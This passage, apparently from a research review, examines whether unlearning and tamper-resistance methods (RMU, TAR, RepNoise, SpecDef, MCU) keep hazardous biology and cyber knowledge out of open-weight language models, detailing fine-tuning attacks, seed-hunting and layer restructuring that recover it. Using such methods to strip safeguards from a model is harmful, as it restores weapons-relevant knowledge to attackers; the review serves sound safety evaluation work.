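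For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues had GPT write paragraphs of general background from public articles related to 15 WMDP questions, excluding direct answers to the test questions. They then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and used GPT-4 to grade the replies from 1 to 10. In one set of runs on Zephyr-7B, the original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

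This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter passages. Training on background material could help a capable model reason its way to an answer, and Hu and colleagues did not report the same training on a model that had never had the knowledge. A high grade from GPT-4 also means only that a reply looks relevant and well written, and an expert might still find it incorrect. The result makes a removal claim hard to believe, but it does not measure how much of the improvement came from recovering old knowledge.

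### What kind of text brings knowledge back

Hu and colleagues found that related text restored unlearned knowledge better than unrelated text, and *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades relearning data by relevance, seemed to confirm this. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some gave the model more training steps than others. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry.

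The filler text contains no facts about Harry Potter, so fine-tuning on it cannot have taught the model any. But Yoon and colleagues measured recovery in this experiment by word overlap with the original model's answers, which could rise partly because the model had gone back to writing ordinary sentences.

In a stricter test on ToFU, only an author's exact full name counted as recovered. One group of relearning questions asked for other authors' names in the same form as the test questions. A second group asked about the forgotten authors, for example where they were born. The first group consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one setting the second group restored none, even though its questions and answers contained those names. Training on the form of the answer mattered more than training on text that contained the answer, which is hard to explain as new learning.

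Yoon and colleagues reduced the effect by paraphrasing the forget set in varied ways before unlearning. This may make unlearning more thorough, or it may only block this one way of recovering the knowledge.

### When a higher score overstates recovery

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the defender's objection new support in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before ToFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of ToFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other invented authors. The model had no knowledge of these people to recover, so the gain must have come from patterns in the questions.

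A test on held-out facts can therefore overstate recovery if its questions share such patterns. Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset passed this check, but the check is not available for their other datasets because Llama 3 had already learned much of that material. For those, they selected questions carefully to limit overlap, keeping only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. The 88% figure is strong evidence, but it depends on that selection. The Harry Potter passages avoid the problem because patterns in multiple-choice questions would not help a model reproduce a novel.

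Feng and colleagues raised a similar doubt about the optimised prefix that brought RMU's biology score to 53.9%. They estimated that a 100-token prefix can carry about 1,500 bits, and that encoding the answers needed for such a score would take about 1,430. This argument is not very convincing by itself, because Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on only a few questions, so it couldn't have encoded the answers to the rest.

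Feng and colleagues overfitted a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions and optimised a prefix on that copy. The same prefix then raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original had not undergone unlearning, so a prefix can raise a score for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Researchers who attack an unlearned model therefore need to run the same attack on the original for comparison.

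Recovery tests can also make a model seem more resistant than it is if they use the wrong data format. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data.

### Whether the recovered answers are usable

A 2026 forum study examined what models write after their scores recover. Its author fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on school mathematics problems and then tested them on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 73.2%. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while the most resistant version rose only from 35.2% to 40.4%. All six scores rose, but the author counted only five of the increases. The sixth model, unlearned with gradient difference, also gained 30 points on MMLU, so the fine-tuning had probably repaired general damage to the model.

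The author also tried a different attack, which removes a direction from the models' activations, and read the explanations the models gave for their newly correct answers. The explanation supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a variant of it. In the other cases, it contradicted the answer or offered no support. A smaller check after the mathematics fine-tuning found a similar pattern.

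Even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the explanation supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time, so much of the incoherence was already present before the attack. But removing the direction had raised RMU's score by 26 points. If 40% of that rise was genuine, only about 10 points represent knowledge that the model could explain.

The samples were small, so the exact shares are uncertain. But mathematics problems can't teach virology, and some of the recovered answers came with sound reasoning. The study is therefore evidence against complete removal, but it also suggests that a recovered WMDP score exaggerates how much help an attacker would get. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap with RMU, where they could easily restore multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

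### Resistance and collapse

A model that does not recover has not necessarily resisted the attack. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied the same relearning attack, fine-tuning on 50 documents from the forget set, to models unlearned with different methods. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on general MMLU subjects:

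| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-then-unlearn | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

The attack changed scores least for gradient ascent and align-then-unlearn, but this does not show that they were the best defences. Align-then-unlearn had not suppressed anything, so there was nothing to restore. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that it was close to guessing on every subject.

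TRIAGE is a set of measurements meant to separate such cases by looking inside the model. For each weight i, it calculates how sensitive the model's error L is to that weight, averaged over a body of text, and then compares the results before and after unlearning:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)² over the text

shift = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖

RMU produced a shift of about 7% on hazardous text but only 0.2% on Wikipedia articles, so it mostly left general text alone. Gradient ascent produced shifts of about 4% on hazardous text and 15% on Wikipedia. When fine-tuning doesn't recover the knowledge, Ataee and Triantafillou treat a large shift on Wikipedia text as a sign that collapse is the reason. Here, the collapse was already visible in the general MMLU score. A collapsed model can also still contain the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou also classed Zephyr-7B as collapsed after gradient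 ascent, yet the attack raised its average biology and cybersecurity score by 16.5 points.

Using the same budget against every safeguard makes it useful to compare how easily each one fails, as long as the models still work. The comparison can't test removal, because the attacker trains on the forget set. Align-then-unlearn gained less than a point from the 50 documents, which suggests that the documents added few answers the original model lacked. They could still have contained answers that the original model knew and RMU had removed. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that their internal measurements do not show whether knowledge is gone. To find out, they would need to take a working model that never had the knowledge, because hazardous text was kept out of its training data from the start, and train it on the same 50 documents.

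## TAR: from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds

Since a short fine-tuning run can undo unlearning, an obvious remedy is to train the model in advance so that such runs fail. In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues released a method for doing this called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The abstract of their September preprint said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between the preprint and the conference paper, they found two faults in their own work, and a group from Princeton and Google showed that slight variations of the same attacks succeeded.

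### Training against simulated attacks

TAR extends the approach of Henderson and colleagues, who simulated an attacker while training a very small model. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model with about eight billion weights.

They begin with Random Mapping, an unlearning method that scrambles activations much as RMU does, but at every layer and with a separate random vector for each token. It reduces this loss:

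mapping loss = average of (1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|) over the hazardous text + prediction error on the retain text

Here h(x) is the model's activations on a token and r(x) is that token's random vector. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a lower loss means the activations point more nearly in the direction of the random vector. Random Mapping alone lowered the WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then restored it to 61.6% on average.

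TAR builds resistance through 750 rounds of further training. In each round, as in Henderson and colleagues' method, the developer attacks a copy of the model and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have produced a worse copy. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps. For biology, the developer uses six variants of the attack, which differ in training text and step size, and tests each attacked copy on hazardous text that the attack did not use.

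Calculating that adjustment exactly would mean tracing the effect of every starting weight through all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model of this size. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed displacement d that moves the weights from θ to θ + d. They calculate which direction of change would help the defender at θ + d, and move θ in that direction. They also test the copy at intervals during the attack, for example every four steps, so that one simulated run can represent attacks of many lengths.

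The measure of a "worse copy" turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had maximised the attacker's prediction error, which has no upper limit. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has an error of about 23, and one that gives it 10⁻²⁰ has an error of about 46. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this objective, the model learned to produce an enormous error during the first few steps of the attack, while the error at later steps stayed low. They switched to entropy, which measures how undecided the model is:

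entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. Entropy is highest when the model considers all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely, and it then equals log 128,256, or about 11.8. With this objective, the attacker's error eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

The full training objective combines this with a term that protects the model's other abilities:

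total loss = λ₁ × average of L₁(θ after attack) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ is the negative entropy of the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text, so reducing it makes those predictions less certain. L₂ is computed on the retain text and adds the model's ordinary prediction error to the squared distance between its current activations and those it had before the simulated attacks began. The two λ values set the balance between tamper resistance and general ability.

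Simulating 64 steps of an attack gave some protection against much longer attacks. In one test with 1,000 steps, the attacker's error never fell below 7, whereas an older unlearning method failed in under 20 steps. Longer simulations made the protection last longer, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computation.

It is less clear how well TAR resists kinds of attack that its training did not simulate. One kind, which combines harmless and hazardous text, broke early versions of TAR. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the training, the biology score after that kind of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. It also suggests that much of the protection depends on anticipating the attack before release.

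### The preprint and the published paper

The main differences between the two versions are these:

| | Preprint, September 2024 | ICLR paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance in the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Attacks on the biology model | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of a test attack | 1,000 steps, with two of 5,000 | 500 steps |
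| Verdict in the abstract | "tamper-resistance is a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |
| Description of the lost general ability | "a modest trade-off" | a 10.6% average loss |
| TAR's average biology score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU's average biology score after attack | 57.7% | 64.9% |

The ICLR version omits the two 5,000-step attacks, which the preprint had described as its strongest. It also softens the caption to a chart of a 1,000-step attack, which in the preprint says that TAR "remains robust" far beyond the 64 simulated steps and now says that it "can be robust". The chart has moved from the main text to an appendix.

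TAR's average score after attack rose even though the attacks were shorter. Tamirisa and colleagues had also retrained the model, corrected a software fault and begun averaging three runs of each attack, so the rise does not show that TAR had become weaker. RMU's average rose even more, although its score before the attacks was the same in both versions. TAR's lead over RMU therefore grew from 26.4 points to 29.7.

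Tamirisa and colleagues also became franker about the damage to general ability, although the damage had not worsened. They measured it with the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard. The 10.6% is the average drop in percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity models, and the same calculation on the preprint's scores gives 11.7.

Raising λ₁ improved tamper resistance less in the ICLR version than in the preprint, for a similar loss on MMLU. In the preprint, raising it from 1 to 4 lowered the biology score after attack by 9.5 points and the MMLU score by 7.6. In the ICLR version, the same change lowered them by 4.7 and 7.8 points. Given the later results, a developer might well prefer λ₁ = 1.

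The later tests also changed the explanation of how TAR works. In the preprint, leaving out Random Mapping, the first stage, raised the average score after attack from 31.3% to 46.9%, and Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that the stage was important for strong resistance. In the ICLR version, leaving it out raised the average only from 35.2% to 35.5%. They now credit Random Mapping with lowering the score before an attack, so the simulated attacks account for nearly all the resistance.

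Other parts of the argument stayed the same. Both versions assume an attacker with limited computation and acknowledge a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The preprint says TAR is "currently not robust" to it, and the ICLR version reports "varying robustness". The ICLR version also drops the word "tractable" from the abstract but keeps it in the analysis and conclusion.

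Tamirisa and colleagues had already written in an appendix to the preprint that tamper resistance "raises the initial costs for adversaries" but that attackers can eventually get around it. The ICLR version repeats the passage. As with RMU, the most careful wording was in the appendix, while the abstract said that attackers "cannot" succeed.

Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version of TAR that protects refusals instead of suppressing knowledge, and its results are the same in both papers. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often against this version than against the ordinary refusal-trained model, averaging 63.9% compared with 72.5%. But before any tampering, they succeeded more often against TAR, 31.4% of the time compared with 14.7%.

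### The average attack and the strongest one

In the ICLR paper, TAR either held almost completely against an attack or gave up a large part of the knowledge. Of the 26 attacks on the biology model, 18 left its score at 30% or below, and the other eight left it between 43% and 68%. The average score of 35.2%, about ten points above guessing, falls between these two groups and doesn't represent a typical attack.

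| Biology score after 500-step attacks | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 attacks | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Attacks that reached at least 50% | 26 | 6 |
| Strongest attack | 71% | 68% |

The undefended model scored 70.5%, so the strongest attack recovered about 94% of what TAR had taken off the score. TAR looks far better than RMU on the average but almost no better on the strongest attack. A determined attacker who has the weights can try several attacks and keep the best result, so the bottom row is more relevant to that case. The average is more useful for estimating how often people would accidentally remove the safeguard, if their fine-tuning resembles the test attacks.

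The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. Twenty of the 26 use the same hazardous text with different training settings, and only two use parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Those two reached 68% and 62%, while the other 24 average about 32%. If the testers had given the parameter-efficient attacks as much total weight as the other 24, TAR's average would have been about 49%.

Each score, even the 68%, is an average of three runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that controls chance elements such as the order of the training text. A reported 43% could come from two runs at 30% and one at 69%, and an attacker with those results would keep the third model.

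TAR appears to have held up better in chemistry and cybersecurity. The strongest of 24 attacks raised the chemistry score to 38%, compared with 47.8% for the undefended model, and the strongest cybersecurity attack reached 36%, compared with 46.4%. In both subjects, the attacks recovered about half of the undefended model's margin over guessing. But Tamirisa and colleagues had no suitable hazardous text on these subjects beyond what they had used to train TAR, so they could not run some of the tests they had used for biology.

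The revised abstract still says that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps", but in the biology results, some of the paper's own 500-step attacks nearly removed them. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that TAR withstood most of the attacks that fine-tuned the whole model for 500 steps.

### Small changes that reversed the results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined how much such results depend on the details of the tests. They attacked TAR's biology model with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, well within the budget claimed in the preprint. They used a corrected version of the model for most tests, as Tamirisa and colleagues had asked. They also tested RepNoise, a related defence, which failed in similar ways.

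They first repeated three of the original attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best score was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The reported scores fell within the range of the new runs, so they were plausible, but repeating the same attack could produce a very different score.

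In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same inconsistency. Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others. Zhang considers this a critical security risk because an attacker needs only one success.

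How much protection is left when an attack works only sometimes? Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run had a 20% chance of success (an invented figure), the attacker would have a 67% chance of succeeding within five runs and an 89% chance within ten. The attacker would need five runs on average, so a 1,000-step attack would take about 5,000 steps in total. That is a real but modest increase in compute, and it falls far short of making the safeguard impossible to remove. The attacker would also have to test the model after each run, which takes little effort with a set of multiple-choice questions.

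Qi and colleagues then changed other details:

- When they ran the attacks with a widely used training program instead of the one written for the TAR paper, the attacks generally became more stable and more successful.
- When they changed how the size of the training steps varied over the course of an attack, an attack that had sometimes failed recovered most of the biology score consistently.
- When they applied the same change to an attack that trained only on TAR's retain text, that attack also recovered most of the score.
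- When they put the test questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full written answers, the first version of TAR scored above 45%, without any attack on its weights.

The chat-format result most undermines the preprint's claim that TAR suppressed the knowledge. The first TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test, which is graded only on the answer letters. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human readers pick out the answers from the model's chat replies, and both found far more correct answers than guessing would produce. The corrected model did not have this weakness.

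As with RMU, the recovery from retain text suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights, but the evidence is slightly weaker here because the retain text may have contained some useful material. It came from a collection of biology-related writing that a language model had sorted into text to forget and text to keep. Still, two 500-step attacks on retain text in the ICLR paper left the score at 24%, so the recovery also depended on how the attack used the text.

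### What TAR does to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing a sentence. Qi and colleagues gave TAR tasks that require written answers, and it did much worse:

| | Original Llama | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
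| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| BBH, mixed reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

A ten-point loss on MMLU may be acceptable in return for a strong safeguard, but few people would want a model that fails 95% of school mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model often wrote nonsense on these tasks. It also answered more harmful requests than the original model, perhaps because the additional training had weakened its refusals. The claim in both abstracts that TAR preserves benign capabilities is therefore hard to accept for the released biology models.

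Correcting the model improved most of these scores but made it worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how improbable the replies were as English text, with higher scores meaning less fluent replies. The original Llama scored 3.8, the first version of TAR scored 5.0, and the corrected version scored 16.4.

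Qi and colleagues also studied why the original attacks often failed. They found that the first few steps of fine-tuning on TAR made extremely large changes to the weights, which they suspect break the model. An attack they designed to avoid this early instability succeeded consistently.

Results in the ICLR paper fit this explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps the hazardous score low after an attack, the general score is also low. The version of TAR without Random Mapping provides stronger evidence. Its biology score fell from 47.3% before the attacks to an average of 35.5% after them. Most of those attacks trained the model on hazardous biology, so the drop is hard to explain unless they damaged the model.

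Breaking the model is a legitimate way to stop an attacker, and Tamirisa and colleagues argue that keeping it useful after tampering is the attacker's responsibility. They acknowledge that ordinary users may also end up with a poor model if their data happens to contain hazardous material. Fine-tuning on economics raised the economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and the hazardous biology score by only two points. But economics is an easy case, and a hospital fine-tuning on virology papers would be taking a larger risk.

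This explanation also affects the claim that TAR increases the effort an attack takes. If TAR worked by making the knowledge slower to relearn, every attacker would need the extra fine-tuning steps. If it works mainly by disrupting the start of fine-tuning, most of the extra work is finding out how to avoid that disruption, and only the first attacker has to do it. Anyone who learns the solution can then recover the knowledge in a run of ordinary length. Qi and colleagues allow that defences like TAR may still increase the effort in some cases, but they did not set out to measure by how much.

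### Documented reasons for the shorter budget

Tamirisa and colleagues found part of the problem themselves. On 14 October 2024, they announced in the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), that hazardous material had contaminated their retain data. They released a corrected model and asked other researchers to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues had already finished testing the first version by then, and they published their paper about two months later.

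In the ICLR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues explain that one of their retain datasets, a collection of instructions and answers, contained a significant amount of material that belonged in the forget set. One part of the training was therefore preserving knowledge that another part was meant to suppress. They say this mistake left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. The explanation is convincing because the knowledge came out when Qi and colleagues used the chat format, which, like the contaminated data, pairs instructions with answers.

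They found the other fault while investigating the varying results that Qi and colleagues had reported. A data-loading component from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented their text only in orders already used in TAR's training. This made the original tests easier to pass than they appeared, because an attacker could use any order.

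After correcting this, Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same variation at 1,000 steps. In five repeats of one attack, the attacker's error stayed high for about 500 steps and then began to differ from run to run. They report that the protection was consistent up to 500 steps against nearly all their attacks. They therefore based the revised scores on 500 steps, which is why the claim changed from thousands of steps to hundreds.

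The other changes in wording have no stated reason. The ICLR paper cites Qi and colleagues and acknowledges five of them for useful discussions, and their paper acknowledges three of TAR's developers. Qi and colleagues had urged developers to limit their claims to attacks they had tested thoroughly, and the new abstract is closer to that advice. But the note on the two faults does not mention the softened claim about tractability, so any link between the advice and that edit is a guess.

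Because the revised claim covers fewer fine-tuning steps, the published criticism only partly applies to it. All the fine-tuning attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR used 1,000 steps. Their results contradict the preprint, but they do not show whether the attack designed to avoid the early instability would also succeed in 500.

Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined security claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The ICLR paper gives a number of fine-tuning steps, which corresponds to the 15 minutes. A rating for TAR would also need a list of tools, and the list would have to exclude parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which many people use because it takes less compute than training the whole model.

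## RepNoise and the search for guarantees that slow an attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues could support their claims for TAR only with tests, and a better attack can always overturn a test result. A mathematical reason why fine-tuning has to be slow would be stronger support. Domenic Rosati and colleagues at Dalhousie University in Canada proposed their first defence, RepNoise, in 2024 and supported it with a partly theoretical argument. In 2026 they proved that a broad class of defences can't stop a capable attacker.

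### How RepNoise works

In *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tried to protect a chat model's refusals from an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers until it complies with harmful requests. They call a defence viable if breaking it would take more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. This is a weaker claim than the prevention claimed in the title. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is titled "Representation Noising: A Defence Mechanism Against Harmful Finetuning", which no longer includes the claim that the method prevents harmful fine-tuning.

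A simple defence is to raise the model's error on harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues found that this mainly changes the last layers. The earlier layers still compute useful activations for harmful text, so fine-tuning soon restores the harmful answers. RepNoise therefore trains the model to reduce a loss with three parts:

total loss = error on harmless text + a × distance between harmful activations and random noise − b × log(error on harmful text)

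Here a and b set how much each part counts. The middle part compares the activations on harmful answers with Gaussian noise, and it shrinks as the two become harder to tell apart. If they were indistinguishable, the activations would contain no information about the text for later layers to use. RepNoise works on every layer, whereas RMU disrupts activations at one.

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-chat and attacked it by fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, at three step sizes. A classifier then estimated how likely each reply to a new question was to be harmful. The undefended model's replies averaged 0.05 before the attacks and between 0.47 and 0.74 after them, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise lowered the model's MMLU score from 46% to 45%, and the model could still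 learn harmless tasks, such as turning descriptions of video games into structured data.

RepNoise has to change the early layers to work. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while applying it, the defence failed completely.

### Attacks that defeated RepNoise

In the main experiments, the defender trained on the same examples that the attacker later used, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge is the best case for a defender. But the overlap made little difference. The harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.12 when they attacked with unseen BeaverTails examples, and at or below 0.14 when they attacked with kinds of harm left out of the defence.

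Data from another source was much more damaging. An attack with 100 questions from HEx-PHI, a different collection of harmful requests, raised the score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples left it at 0.06. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence cut the score under the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01. RepNoise trained on BeaverTails also failed against fine-tuning on toxic text. The weakest of those attacks produced a toxicity score of 0.63, compared with 0.40 for a model with no defence.

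Rosati and colleagues did not consider this a major limitation, because machine-learning methods generally do worse on unfamiliar data. That reasoning is sound for most applications but not for a safeguard on public weights, where the attacker chooses the data.

Some attacks with the original data also worked. A larger step size raised the score to 0.74 with 10,000 examples, and a second pass through the data broke the defence at some step sizes. The results were so sensitive to the random seed that Rosati and colleagues did not report averages over seeds. With one seed, the defence held for three passes, but with another it failed against an attack it had resisted in the main experiments.

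These results are in an appendix, but the paper acknowledges in its limitations section that "it is still possible to find ways to defeat" RepNoise with higher learning rates and more data. Qi and colleagues later found similar weaknesses when they tested RepNoise alongside TAR.

### Making fine-tuning slow by design

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked what determines how many steps fine-tuning takes, and whether a developer can raise that number before release. Training converges when the error settles near a minimum, and the convergence rate is how quickly it gets there.

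The rate depends on curvature, or how sharply the slope of the error changes as the weights change. Take a model with a single weight w and an error of ½Lw², which is lowest at zero. The slope is Lw, so a training step of size η gives

new w = w − ηLw = (1 − ηL)w

If the step size η is larger than 2/L, each step moves w further from zero, and training diverges. With a curvature L of one million, η has to stay below two millionths. Greater curvature therefore requires smaller steps and more of them, until the steps are too small to have a useful effect at the computer's numerical precision.

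For the best method that uses only slopes, a standard result gives the number of steps that is enough to bring the error within ε of its minimum:

steps ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

where d is the distance between the starting weights and the solution. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies this number by about 100. The formula assumes that the error surface is bowl-shaped around the solution. It also describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that every attack on a particular model needs that many steps.

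Rosati and colleagues chose to increase curvature rather than increase d or trap the attacker in a bad minimum. Useful fine-tuned weights usually lie close to the original ones, so d is hard to increase, and bad minima are rare, hard to find and easy to escape.

Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), does this without changing what the model outputs. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3. SpecDef could replace it with a layer that multiplies by 3,000,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.000001. The result is the same, but if fine-tuning increases the second number by just 0.0001, the model breaks because the pair now multiplies its input by 303 instead of 3.

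A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by some factor and inserts a compensating layer next to each. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the curvature that rises with these singular values if the directions of neighbouring parts of the network are aligned closely enough.

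With a factor of 10,000, an unlearned version of Llama 3.1 8B broke down after about ten steps of fine-tuning on WMDP biology questions, at every step size tested. Rosati and colleagues, like Tamirisa and colleagues, count a broken model as a successful defence. Attacks using three optimisers that account for curvature also failed once the factor was high enough. Before any attack, even a factor of one billion changed scores on general benchmarks by at most about one point.

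But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. In 2024, the group had required a defended model to remain trainable on harmless tasks, a condition SpecDef fails. It would keep a hospital from accidentally removing a safeguard only by preventing it from adapting the model at all.

A weak version of SpecDef can even help the attacker, because greater curvature speeds up learning as long as the model doesn't break. At the smallest step size tested, a RepNoise model still resisted harmful fine-tuning after 2,597 steps. After Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef with a factor of 1,000, the same kind of attack succeeded in about 40 steps.

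### Why an adaptive attacker escapes the guarantee

SpecDef's guarantee assumes that the attacker fine-tunes the network as the developer released it. But someone who has the weights can restructure the network first. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could undo the defense by combining the layers SpecDef had separated. Since a future method might disguise those layers, they also proved a more general result.

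Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n layers. By adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, the attacker can spread each large stretch over several smaller ones and reduce the largest value to

M^(1/k)

The attacker can then split a stretch of one million into three successive stretches of 100. If fine-tuning works at 100, the attacker needs three layers in place of one. If the defender raises the stretch from one million to one trillion, the attacker still needs only six. The split doesn't change the model's outputs, so the model keeps all its abilities.

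A second theorem rules out the obvious alternatives for the defender. If the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not greatly amplify signals, then only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, and the attacker can rewrite those matrices.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack applies to any open-weight safeguard that works by slowing convergence. The theorems cover only changes that raise curvature while leaving the outputs the same. The case against other ways of slowing convergence relies on earlier research and informal arguments. The theorems also do not cover models that never learned the hazardous material.

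The experiments give some idea of the price. Rosati and colleagues protected every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, and measured how much larger an attacker had to make it before fine-tuning worked again:

| Factor used by the defender | Growth in model size needed by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is a small obstacle for a model of this size, but it could be a considerable one for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, limited computing power meant the attack could be tested with only one protected layer. In that test, three added layers were enough to defeat a factor of one billion.

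These costs also apply only if the defender has found a way to disguise the extra layers. For SpecDef as published, combining the layers would presumably cost an attacker much less. Rosati and colleagues say that even a substantial training cost would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

### Existing methods under a wider search

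In the same paper, Rosati and colleagues tested ten existing defences against relearning. Nine were public versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct or its 3.1 update that researchers had modified with unlearning or tamper-resistant training. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. They tried five step sizes with three random seeds each, and stopped a run when the model scored above 60% or had trained for 510 steps.

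| Method | Score before attack | Result at the smallest step size | Result at the largest step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 63.1% after 46 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 65.0% after 33 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 66 steps |

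At the largest step size, all nine passed 60% in an average of 66 steps or fewer. A tester who tried only the smallest step size would have concluded that TAR was almost immune to relearning. The tenth model, whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its original training data, lasted longest, at about 126 steps.

The test is a fair measure of resistance, because an attacker doesn't care whether a model recovers knowledge or learns it again. TAR made the attack take more than six times as many steps, but 66 steps is still a very short run. The test does not show how much old knowledge survived unlearning. The model without a safeguard gained more than 12 points in ten steps, so the training questions must have taught it something about biology or about how the questions work.

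### A newer method that claims improved resistance

Claims for newer unlearning methods tend to be weaker. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) claims "substantially improved resistance" for its method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), but does not claim that the method prevents relearning.

They started by looking at how unlearning changes a model's activations. Most of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activations on hazardous text lies along a few dominant directions, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along those. Relearning then reverses the changes there, often by more than 90%, while it reverses much less of the change in the minor directions. Using a simplified, linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues estimate

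share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c·v·t)

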